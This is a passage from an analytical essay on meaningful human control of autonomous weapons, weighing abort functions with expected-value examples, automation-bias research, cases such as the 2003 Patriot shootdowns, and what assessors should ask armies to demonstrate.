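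Suppose, using invented figures, that destroying a lawful target has a value of 1, killing someone wrongly has a value of −9, and doing nothing has a value of 0. An operator has found a target and estimates a 95 per cent chance that it is lawful. The army can strike at once with a weapon that nobody can stop, or wait until it is certain what the target is and accept a 30 per cent chance of losing the target. It can also launch a drone that an operator may be able to stop if the target proves unlawful.

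| Choice | Calculation | Expected value | Wrongful killings per 100 such cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike with an unstoppable weapon | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 9 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Wait for certain identification | 0.95 × 0.70 × 1 | 0.665 | 0 |
| Launch with an 80% chance of stopping a mistaken attack | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.20 × 9 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Launch with a 20% chance of stopping a mistaken attack | 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 0.80 × 9 | 0.59 | 4 |

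A commander who compared the unstoppable strike only with doing nothing would order it, because 0.50 is more than zero. Arrow and Fisher would object that the commander overlooked the option of waiting, which is worth more.

On these figures, attacking with a reliable abort function is even better than waiting, because the army can act now and keep learning. The two options are equally good when the operator can stop about 37 per cent of mistaken attacks, so an army that doubts it can stop that many should wait.

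These results assume that the operator never stops a lawful attack by mistake. If the operator wrongly stopped one lawful attack in ten, the value of launching with an 80 per cent chance of stopping a mistake would fall from 0.86 to 0.765. If the operator wrongly stopped more than about one in five lawful attacks, waiting would again be the better choice.

The example also assumes that an escaped target does no harm. If every escape did as much harm as a successful strike does good, waiting would be worth only 0.38, less than the unstoppable strike. The example also counts an aborted attack on a civilian as harmless, though someone who has watched a drone dive at them and turn away at the last moment has suffered some harm.

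### How an abort function can increase wrongful deaths

An army that can stop most of its mistakes has less reason to avoid making them. Let *p* be the chance that the target is lawful and *s* the chance of stopping a mistaken attack. With the values above, launching is worth

*p* − 9(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*).

If nobody can stop the weapon, this is positive only when *p* is above 0.90. If the operator can stop 80 per cent of mistaken attacks, it is positive when *p* is above about 0.64. On this reasoning, the army is then allowed to attack people it is far less sure about.

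If every launch is exactly at the threshold, 100 launches without an abort function wrongly kill 10 people. With an abort function, about 36 of 100 launches are aimed at someone who is not a lawful target. The operators stop about 29 of these attacks, and the rest wrongly kill about 7 people. Each launch is therefore less likely to kill someone wrongly, but many more targets meet the lower standard. If the army launches more than 1.4 times as often, it wrongly kills more people than it did with the unstoppable weapon. If it launches twice as often, it wrongly kills about 14 people instead of 10.

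The factor of 1.4 applies only at those thresholds. An army that kept attacking well-identified targets and added a few doubtful ones could increase its launches further before it lost the benefit. The thresholds also assume that the only alternative to attacking is to let the target go. If the army could wait instead, with the same 30 per cent chance of losing the target, it would need a certainty of about 0.97 without the abort function and 0.86 with it. Total wrongful deaths would then start to rise once launches had increased by only about 13 per cent.

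Overestimating the abort function is even more dangerous. Suppose the army lowers its standard to 0.64 because it believes its operators can stop 80 per cent of mistaken attacks, but they can stop only 20 per cent. A hundred launches then kill about 29 people wrongly, nearly three times as many as the unstoppable weapon killed under the stricter standard. Most of the public evidence about abort functions comes from manufacturers, so an army could easily make this mistake. Until it has tested the function under realistic conditions, it should decide whether to launch as if the function did not exist.

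### Whether anyone may put a price on a wrongful death

By this calculation, lowering the threshold is justified. Every additional launch has a positive expected value, so the army should accept the additional deaths. Anyone who finds this conclusion repugnant must think either that 9 is too low or that no number could be right.

The objection that no number could be right is based on rights. A civilian who has done nothing to become liable to attack has a right not to be killed, and destroying nine enemy guns elsewhere does not compensate for violating it. Making the number infinite would not solve the problem, because it would forbid every attack with any chance of error, and no army could fight under that rule. People who believe in such rights but aren't pacifists therefore have to say how much risk of wrongful death an army may impose on someone.

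One way to answer this is to apply Simpson and Müller's standard that an army's new weapons must not put enemy civilians in greater danger. Suppose a drone's sensors indicate a 95 per cent chance that one civilian is a fighter and a 70 per cent chance that a second is. With an unstoppable weapon, the army attacks only the first. With an 80 per cent abort chance and the lower threshold, it attacks both, and each has a 20 per cent chance of dying. The abort function makes the first civilian much safer but endangers the second, who would otherwise have been left alone. The army would find it hard to justify this to the second civilian, just as the government in Lenman's example could not justify policy F to the million people whose risk it raised.

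The army can avoid this by keeping the threshold at 0.90 even when it has a good abort function. A hundred launches at that threshold kill 2 people wrongly instead of 10, and nobody faces an attack that the army would not have made with the unstoppable weapon. The law of war supports this policy, because the duty to verify a target before attacking is no weaker when the attacker can cancel the attack.

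Under this policy, the army gives up lawful strikes. If those strikes would only have made its soldiers safer, Simpson and Müller's standard requires it to accept losing them. The policy is harder to defend when the strikes would have stopped guns from shelling a town, because civilians would then be at risk whether or not the army launched.

### Where the criterion comes from

No author appears to have proposed shot reversibility, under that name, as the test of meaningful human control. The criterion draws on accounts that treat the power to intervene as one requirement among several. Roff and Moyes, for example, include this power within one of their four elements of meaningful human control. Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as a supervisory relationship in which an operator has "direct oversight and intervention" over what a system does, though they recommend command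 instead of meaningful human control.

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, lists "reversibility against operational necessity" among the trade-offs in a decision to use force. The list appears in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code*, which he adapted from a talk in June 2026. Omand treats reversibility as one consideration to weigh against others, so an attack that nobody can reverse might still be right if the need were great enough.

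*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) goes furthest towards singling out the power to stop. It proposes a score from 0 to 1 for a state's control over a cyber weapon, with these illustrative weights:

| What the score measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Ability to override the weapon in real time | 0.30 |
| Understanding of the system | 0.25 |
| Ability to predict its actions | 0.25 |
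| Time to intervene | 0.10 |
| Ability to audit its decisions afterwards | 0.10 |

A weapon gets full marks for override if a designated operator can always abort an attack, and half marks if the abort order needs a channel that may be unavailable. A drone whose radio link an enemy can jam would presumably get half marks. The paper gives override the largest weight because, on its reading, the European Union's AI Act and guidance from the ICRC both treat the ability to abort in real time as a main difference between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy. It acknowledges finding no published study on which to base the weights.

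Override has the largest weight, but it does not determine the score by itself. A weapon that nobody can stop scores 0.70 if it is perfect on everything else, and a weapon with a permanent abort button but zero on everything else scores 0.30. Because the parts are added together, a weapon whose operator has a perfect button but no time to press it loses only 0.10, even though the button is then useless. It would make more sense to multiply the marks for override and time, so that a zero for either reduced their combined mark to zero.

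### Control over an attack that nobody can recall

The power to stop an attack after firing does not seem necessary for meaningful human control, because if it were, nobody could ever have such control over a bullet. A sniper may watch a man for an hour, confirm that he is directing mortar fire, and wait for a passer-by to leave before shooting. It is hard to think of any part of that moral decision that someone or something else has made.

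Devitt makes a similar point about archery. An expert archer prepares the shot, senses the changing wind and releases the arrow during a lull. In her view, this skill and timing give the archer meaningful control. The archer exercises that control before the release, and nothing they could do afterwards would add to it.

A guided torpedo is a harder case because it steers itself for much longer than a bullet flies. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* that such a torpedo makes no moral decision when it hits its target and only carries out one that people made before launch. Crews can steer some torpedoes after launch through a trailing wire, so the example works best for those without one. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes "fire-and-forget" munitions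 in much the same way.

Van Diggelen and his co-authors contrast the torpedo with an intelligent naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain type of ship, and with an uncrewed boat that attacks any vessel it classifies as a threat. People have described the mine's target less precisely than the torpedo's, and the boat has to interpret the word "threat". On their definition, people have meaningful control only if they can make all the moral decisions and machines make none. The torpedo meets this definition, but the boat probably does not. They admit that no clear boundary separates carrying out a decision from making one, and they leave it to experts to judge how much freedom a machine has in interpreting its orders.

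The torpedo example shows that people can make a decision in advance, but it depends on the decision remaining right until impact. If a ferry crosses the torpedo's path or the target's crew raises a white flag, the people who fired it can no longer correct their decision, even though they made all of it themselves. Shot reversibility measures only whether people can correct an attack, not whether they made the decision to attack.

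A supporter of the criterion could modify it to deal with the bullet by considering how much can change between a person's last chance to influence the attack and the moment of harm. A bullet that flies for less than half a second leaves almost no time for a surrender. During a torpedo's run of several minutes, little can change in an empty ocean, but a great deal can change in a busy strait. Far too much can change while a loitering munition searches farmland for two hours without a communications link. This seems a better test than whether a weapon has an abort button, though it is only as good as people's estimates of how quickly the situation might change.

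Another defence is to apply the criterion only to weapons that choose their own targets. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) takes a position close to this, arguing that states should prohibit weapons with a person out of the loop, but that some weapons with a person on the loop may be acceptable under restrictive conditions. The sniper and the archer are not counterexamples to this view because in both cases a person chooses the target.

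The power to stop an attack is only one way to protect people from autonomous weapons. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, recommends combining several kinds of control because the user of such a weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. An army can restrict the weapon's targets, area and running time and give it fail-safe mechanisms. The army can also keep civilians out of the area, use the weapon only where there are none, or have someone supervise the weapon and intervene.

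These measures can partly replace one another. Omand contrasts a tethered sea mine in a declared minefield with an autonomous system in a crowded city, and it would be strange to demand the same power to intervene in both cases. If an army could ensure that no protected person or object would enter an area, and that no one there would surrender, an abort function would add little. It is easier to be sure of this when the targets are uncrewed decoys or missiles than when they are radars with human crews. Boulanin and colleagues note that ethical concerns may require tighter limits on weapons used against people than the law does.

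Peter Lee, an ethicist at the University of Portsmouth, treats the ethics of war as a matter of better and worse choices in seemingly impossible situations. On that approach, shot reversibility may be more useful for comparing weapons than for declaring them acceptable. An army choosing between two otherwise identical drones should take the one it can stop, but the other may still be under meaningful human control.

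### An abort button without control

The power to stop an attack is not enough to make human control meaningful. Roff and Moyes denied that someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer signals them to is in control. Someone who could press "stop" but can see nothing of the target is not in control either, because they can only guess when to press it.

More time to stop an attack does not help if the operators learn nothing during it. Van Diggelen and his co-authors describe a choice that an American colonel faced in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters were shooting from the roof of a small apartment building, and the soldiers did not know whether there were families inside. They could destroy the building, go in after the fighters or withdraw. Suppose they had sent a drone with an abort button that worked until the last second. If its camera showed only the roof, they would have known no more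 about the rooms below at the end of its dive than at the beginning, so Arrow and Fisher's option to wait would have had no value.

The operator may also have the information but no time to act on it. Van Diggelen's group compares this to a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver becomes a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a fault in the system's design without having been in control of the system. An abort button that works until two seconds before impact could put a drone operator in the same position. After a civilian's death, investigators would find that a trained person had a working button and did not press it. They could not fairly blame that person without knowing when the danger became visible.

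The link may also fail, and an operator with a picture, time and a good link may still need a superior's permission to abort. In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) adds the problem of operators who can intervene but have no continuing obligation to do so. He writes that meaningful control cannot consist in "having a kill-switch that you'll never touch". He proposes the term "mindful human control", which would require the operator to be present, attentive and aware of their own biases and tiredness. For example, the controls could prevent an operator from approving an attack before checking other sources for civilians near the target.

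Holland Michel is right that an unused switch gives no protection, but he is too confident that mindfulness is precise enough to measure. Investigators can find out whether an operator opened a second video feed, but it is harder to find out whether the operator thought about what it showed. He also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act. If so, an operator with six seconds to stop a dive cannot act mindfully, and his standard would exclude most last-second interventions. His proposed check before approval avoids this problem because it happens while there is still time.

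The power to stop an attack gives even an attentive operator with everything they need only a veto. Having a veto over a decision is not the same as making it, just as a passenger who can pull a train's emergency brake is not driving the train. By van Diggelen's definition, a drone that chooses a person to attack has made a moral decision, even if an operator could have overruled it.

A defender of supervised weapons can argue that an operator who watches the whole attack and deliberately lets it continue has effectively approved it. This is a good argument as long as the operator is paying attention. But if the operator is distracted, hesitates or loses the link, only a weapon that needs approval will hold its fire.

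Suppose, with the earlier figures, that an operator judges every target correctly but is out of contact in one case in five. If the operator has a veto, the army destroys all 95 lawful targets in every 100 cases and wrongly kills one person. If the army needs the operator's approval, it destroys only 76 lawful targets but kills nobody wrongly. If one wrongful death cancels out the value of destroying nine lawful targets, the average value per case is 0.86 with a veto and 0.76 with approval, so the veto is better. Approval is better if a wrongful death cancels out more than 19. The choice again depends on a weighting that many people think nobody is entitled to set.

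### A qualified criterion

These cases support a narrower claim about weapons that select their own targets. People have meaningful control over such a weapon only if one of them can stop its attack up to the point where little of moral importance is likely to change before impact. They don't need this ability if they have made sure in advance that the weapon will encounter nothing it must not hit. The person who can stop the attack needs current information about the target, enough time to act on it, a working link to the weapon, and both the authority and the duty to intervene. The army must also require as much certainty before starting an attack as it would if nobody could stop the weapon.

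Even if these conditions are met, someone who thinks that a machine must never choose a human target will object to a supervised drone, and van Diggelen's definition leads to the same result. Wood would object that a careful commander can have control without meeting them. The criterion is more useful to people who would accept some autonomous attacks but do not think that a commander's plans can anticipate everything.

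The criterion does not apply to a self-guiding torpedo fired at a particular warship, because a person chose the ship. A loitering munition that searches inhabited farmland without a link to its operator does not meet the criterion. The same munition with a good link might, if it sent back clear pictures, flew slowly enough for its operator to react and did not attack when the link failed. Its operator would also have to notice mistakes and act on them often enough. An army cannot tell from the munition's design whether operators will stop 80 per cent of mistaken attacks or 20 per cent, so it has to test them.

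## Checking that a supervisor can intervene in time

Research on how people supervise machines suggests that operators often agree with a machine when they should not, particularly when they are short of time. A drone's operators may therefore fail to stop some mistaken attacks even when their controls work.

### Fast and deliberate reasoning

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey starts from a distinction psychologists make between two kinds of reasoning. People use fast, automatic reasoning to ride a bicycle or play tennis, and slower, deliberate reasoning for something like a diplomatic decision. Deliberate reasoning requires attention and memory, so stress or pressure to answer quickly easily disrupts it.

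A supervisor's first judgment comes from fast reasoning, which has four weaknesses that matter when supervising a weapon. People reasoning fast resolve ambiguity without noticing any doubt. They invent intentions, so an observer who sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck may decide that they are loading rifles. They tend to believe suggestions, including a computer's suggestion of a target. They also overlook missing evidence, so they may mistake a man firing a rifle for a fighter because they haven't looked around and seen the wolf hunting his goats.

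An operator with 7 seconds to notice a change, understand it and decide what to do will rely largely on fast reasoning. This may be good enough for recognising a bus, but it is much less suitable for considering whether the drone has made a mistake, and without doubts the operator has no reason to abort the attack.

Sharkey uses this psychology to judge the five levels of control that Amoroso and Tamburrini later borrowed from him. He is stricter than they are:

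| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal, if the person knows the situation, has time to deliberate and can abort |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | Possibly acceptable, if the person has time to assess each one |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | Unacceptable, because people come to trust the program |
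| 4 | A program attacks unless a person vetoes it | Unacceptable, because a short time for a veto leaves no room for doubt |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks alone | Unacceptable |

His verdict on level 3 is the most surprising, since many people would think requiring approval is the safe arrangement. His evidence is an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings, in which operators supervised Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight with a computer's help. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators at level 3 were significantly less accurate.

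This is a good reason to distrust approvals, but it doesn't clearly separate level 2 from level 3. Sharkey himself warns that people tend to accept the first target on a ranked list, and someone who always does so is only approving the program's choice. Whether operators have the time and information to form their own view seems to matter more than the level.

The best-known failures of human supervision occurred in a defensive system of the kind for which Amoroso and Tamburrini allow level 4.

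### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar detects and identifies objects in the sky, and a computer control station manages the launch of missiles against them. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the manufacturer, Raytheon, has said the system has "automated operations" that people can override.

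During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the systems had misidentified the aircraft as enemy missiles. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, 18 per cent of Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft. With two such incidents, that implies only about 11 engagements in all.

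Investigators and commanders gave different explanations. SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel thought the Patriots had too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The panel also blamed poor identification equipment and the army's inability to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed a faulty transponder, which should have identified the Tornado as friendly. The command said in a statement quoted by Aerospace Daily & Defense Report that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed existing procedures.

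According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, Michael Vane, the general in charge of air-defence artillery, was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", so he asked the laboratory for a review. A later report from the think tank CNAS (2017) attributes the shootdowns to a "complex mix of human and machine failures".

These explanations are compatible. A broken transponder could explain why the system misidentified the Tornado, but not why nobody corrected it. If the crew followed procedures, as Central Command said, the army had trained them to supervise the system in a way that failed to catch its mistake. The shootdowns show that a trained crew and an override are not enough to guarantee that a mistaken attack is stopped, but they do not show how often crews successfully overrode a Patriot.

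Teaching crews to distrust their machines would not solve the problem. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the combat system on the *USS Vincennes* had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It causes errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

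Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from a supposed AI program or human analyst, and could change their answer.

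People's knowledge and experience of AI affected how often they changed their answer after AI advice. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

The curve shows how often people changed their minds, not how often they were wrong to do so. Participants could barely tell the aircraft apart, averaging 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds when guessing would have given them 2.5, so they had good reason to listen to advice.

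Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

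The cadets changed 8.5 per cent of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but only 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably misleading, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and kept it. If 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in 44 per cent of them, there were about 519 such trials, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues count. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

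West Point's training may explain the cadets' better results, but the experiment cannot establish this. The cadets volunteered, knew more about AI than the public and did much better in the practice rounds. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets did, when AI tools were less common.

Kahn and colleagues call their results the "first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population". But the cadets were not drone operators, and nobody's life depended on their answers. They also judged each aircraft before they saw the advice, whereas a drone's operator may see the machine's classification first. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, which are a particular danger for a person on the loop.

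Other research suggests that conditions matter at least as much as character. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the other studies that did so found weaker evidence of bias. Many participants in the remaining studies were online workers with no stake in the result. Drone operators have expertise and a great deal at stake, so they may be less prone to automation bias.

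The effort needed to intervene also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when doing so took extra work.

More accurate machines may make supervision harder. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a drone is right 199 times in 200, its operator gets little practice at disagreeing with it. The army will still suffer fewer mistakes than with a poor drone, but it should not assume that the operator will catch those that remain.

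### Approving targets in Gaza

In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call reported that officers had often spent about 20 seconds approving a target suggested by Lavender, an AI program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources, unnamed intelligence officers, said the check was mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

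In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

The public evidence does not settle how long a typical approval took. But the explanation that Kahn and colleagues prefer would not make the approvals more meaningful. If commanders accept a certain error rate in advance and tell their staff to work on that basis, an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds may be following orders rather than showing personal bias. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that such procedures can cause harm if they require people to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants.

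Whether 20 seconds is enough also depends on what the supervisor has to check. It would be ample time to see that a bus has stopped beside a radar lorry, but far too little to review the evidence that a named man belongs to an armed group, especially when the target doesn't require such a quick decision.

### How much of the outcome the operator decides

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure a person's influence over what a machine does. They ask how much uncertainty about the outcome remains once the machine's output is known. For a weapon that classifies objects and leaves the final choice to an operator, the measure is

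human share = *H*(*Z* | *Y*) / *H*(*Z*).

Here *Y* is the machine's classification of an object, and *Z* is whether the object is attacked. *H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If an attack has probability *p*, the entropy of *Z* is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). This is 1 bit when an attack is as likely as not, and 0 when the outcome is certain. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty about *Z* that remains once *Y* is known.

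Suppose a drone classifies half of the objects it finds as targets. If its operator always follows the classification, half of the objects are attacked, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. But anyone who knows the classification of an object also knows whether an attack will follow. *H*(*Z* | *Y*) is therefore 0, and so is the operator's share. The other rows in this table assume that the operator overrules both classifications equally often:

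| What the operator does | Uncertainty left once the classification is known | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0 bits | 0% |
| Overrules it once in 100 cases | 0.08 bits | 8% |
| Overrules it once in 10 cases | 0.47 bits | 47% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 bit | 100% |

The last row shows a weakness in the measure, which captures how much influence an operator has but not whether that influence is good. An operator who carefully checks every classification and finds them all correct scores zero, as does one who approves them without looking, so an assessor cannot distinguish the two from the score alone.

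It also doesn't settle who is to blame. Douer and Meyer measure causal responsibility, and they share the worry that operators may become "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little control over. But someone who had the time and the duty to check a target but didn't is at fault even if their causal share was zero.

For their more important result, Douer and Meyer assume perfectly rational operators, who know how accurate the machine is and make the best use of its advice. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 per cent. These operators defer because the machine is usually right and overruling it more often would cause more mistakes, not because of automation bias.

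Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their model supports this when the operator has less information than the machine. It also shows that the operator can play a real role by providing information the machine lacks. For example, an operator with a second camera or a report from a patrol in the village can correct a drone, even if the drone is much better at recognising vehicles.

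The model does not include time, so it can represent approving an attack and vetoing one as equivalent. They are not equivalent when the operator is slow or distracted.

### One supervisor and ten drones

Suppose ten drones lock on to ten different targets at once and will all strike 18 seconds later. One operator needs 8 seconds to check a target, so the operator can check only two, and the other eight drones strike unchecked targets. If an abort order takes 2 seconds to transmit and carry out, the second check ends at 16 seconds, just in time to stop that strike. Checking all ten targets would take five operators.

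Even an operator who never makes a mistake has too little time to check every target. An operator who cannot tell which two targets most need checking will stop, on average, only 20 per cent of the mistaken attacks. With the values used earlier for lawful strikes and wrongful deaths, an army with that success rate should instead wait until it has identified a target with certainty.

An army could stagger the attacks. If one drone locks on every 10 seconds, a single operator can check every target, with 2 seconds to spare each time. But one difficult case would put the operator behind, and nobody can work at that pace for long. Alternatively, the drones could alert the operator only to the targets identified with the lowest confidence. This works if most of the mistakes are among those targets, but the operator would not be alerted to a target misidentified with high confidence.

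A button that stops all ten drones at once would be useful if a ceasefire began, but it is less useful against individual errors. If each attack has a 5 per cent chance of being mistaken, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the ten is mistaken. An operator who pressed the button because of that risk alone would usually cancel ten lawful attacks.

Air forces are already planning for one person to supervise several drones. Enemark's *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* discusses armed drones that would accompany a crewed fighter jet. Frank Kendall, then secretary of the US Air Force, envisaged each jet's pilot managing up to five drones, much as a quarterback calls plays. At 8 seconds each, checking five targets would take 40 seconds, during which the pilot would also have to fly and watch for enemies. The head of Boeing's programme for such drones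 has acknowledged that their data could overload the pilot.

The arrangement has clear advantages over control from another continent. A short radio link is harder for an enemy to jam, and it spares the pilot the delay of a satellite link, which Enemark puts at a few seconds. Saving those seconds is a substantial gain when the abort window is only 16 seconds.

### What a human mistake shows

People also attack the wrong target when no machine is involved. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a battle in the mountains of Khost, Afghanistan, in August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight and had taken casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong place. Two Rangers were wounded,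 and one nearly lost his sight.

Ramos thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he opposes letting a machine make the decision. He argues that close combat depends on judging people's intentions in confusing scenes, for example whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding or planting a bomb. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less confusing.

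His story supports the first half of this lesson better than the second. He had experienced soldiers and several sources of information, and human judgment still failed. A defender of autonomous weapons could say that this is why a reliable machine should decide. Ramos can reply that no machine is yet reliable enough in close combat, but that is a claim about performance, which trials could test. His experience does support getting a second opinion from something that isn't tired or under fire. The same reasoning applies when a drone makes the first identification and a person provides the second opinion.

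The research organisation CNA (2018) argues that diplomats should focus less on the process of human control and more on reducing mistaken attacks. A monograph from US Army War College Press (2026) similarly urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement rather than fixate on what operators can do after they activate a weapon.

An army can prevent many errors before launch, but the supervisor still needs to be tested. If an army claims that its operators catch the remaining errors, any assessment of the outcome must include how often they succeed. The most informative test compares the mistakes that people make alone, those the drone makes alone, and those they make together. If the drone makes as many mistakes with its operator as without, the operator does not improve safety. Someone who thinks that a machine must never decide to kill would still want a person there,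 but would have to defend that on grounds other than accuracy.

### What could help supervisors

Limiting how many drones each operator supervises is the most dependable remedy, because it works without changing how operators think. But it requires more operators, and armies want autonomous drones partly because they don't have enough, so they will be tempted to follow the limit in training and exceed it in battle. A limit on simultaneous attacks would be better than one on drones in the air, since one person may be able to safely watch ten drones that are only searching.

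Requiring operators to give reasons could make them think more deliberately. According to Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs encourage people to examine a program's output critically and check it independently. For example, an operator might have to record the evidence that a lorry carries a radar before approving an attack on it. The requirement should apply only to approving an attack, because the experiment with 2,784 people suggests that fewer operators would stop one if they had to justify doing so. Giving reasons also takes time, so the requirement is of little use during a dive, and operators under pressure may soon learn to enter the same phrase every time.

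Real errors are rare, so instructors can rehearse aborts by planting mistakes in simulated attacks and recording how often operators intervene. The software might target a surrendering soldier, for example, or label an ambulance as a military lorry. Instructors should mix these exercises with many simulated lawful attacks, because operators who expect a trick every time will be unusually alert.

Such tests need to be fairly large. If operators stop all of 20 planted mistakes, their true success rate could be as low as 86 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. To show that their success rate is above 95 per cent, they would have to stop 59 planted mistakes in a row. It takes far fewer trials to identify an operator who stops only one mistake in five.

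Some military researchers have proposed using brain-computer interfaces to help operators respond faster. These devices turn brain signals into commands and can also send data to the brain. They sit on the scalp or, for a stronger signal, inside the skull. Enemark grants that such an interface might let a pilot override a drone sooner, because brain signals are faster than hand movements, but he opposes the idea for two reasons.

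His first concern is what would happen to captured pilots. A prisoner is normally *hors de combat*, but one with an implant might still be able to summon an armed drone. The enemy could then regard the prisoner as a continuing threat and kill him or remove the implant by force. Captors who couldn't tell which pilots had implants might treat every captured pilot this way. An army could design the implant to shut down on capture, but its enemy would have little reason to trust that the implant was off.

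Enemark also fears that a pilot who receives a drone's data directly in the brain might feel at one with its software. Overriding the software would then no longer make sense to the pilot, and the device would have destroyed the independence it was meant to protect. This is speculative, as he recognises, since nobody has flown a drone formation this way in combat. The objection is still serious because a supervisor is useful only as a separate source of judgment.

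In practice, the interface may not help much. In the earlier example, the operator spent 7 seconds noticing, understanding and deciding. Pressing a button takes a fraction of a second, so a device that only replaced the button would save very little time. To save more, it would have to help the operator understand the situation faster, and a faster flow of data does not guarantee that.

### What an assessor should ask to see

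Someone who has to judge an army's claim that its operators can stop a mistaken attack should ask for:

- **Timed trials.** These should record when each problem became visible, when the operator gave the order and when the drone turned away, and they should include failures.
- **Results for planted mistakes.** The army should report how many mistaken attacks its operators stopped and how many lawful ones they stopped by error. The operators should be the people who will do the job, tested late in a shift and under jamming.
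- **A comparison without the operator.** This shows whether supervision reduced the number of mistakes.
- **The busiest minute.** The assessor needs to know how many attacks one person may have to check at once, and how long each check takes.
- **The operator's screen.** It should show what the operator can see that the drone's software has not already used or filtered out.
- **What operators know about the drone's errors.** They need error rates for the places and targets they will actually face, not just an overall figure from the manufacturer.
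- **The orders.** These should state who may abort without asking permission, what happens if the operator does nothing, and whether anyone has suffered for stopping an attack that turned out to be lawful.
- **Records of real attacks.** If operators have approved thousands and never stopped one, the assessor should find out whether the drone was always right or nobody was really checking.

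## Building moral rules into a weapon

An operator who has 18 seconds to check ten diving drones will miss some mistakes. Onboard software that withheld fire from unlawful targets would help, particularly since it would keep working when the radio link fails. Engineers have been trying to build such software since at least 2008, and the former intelligence chief David Omand has recently argued that it is within reach.

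Some moral rules are harder to build into a weapon than others. A prohibition that leaves nothing to weigh, such as an order never to strike anything inside a marked area around a hospital, can be written as a list of coordinates. Other rules require judgment, such as whether the deaths of four farmers would be excessive compared with the military value of destroying one radar. To program that judgment, the programmer has to know the right answer for cases nobody has seen yet, or build something that can find it.

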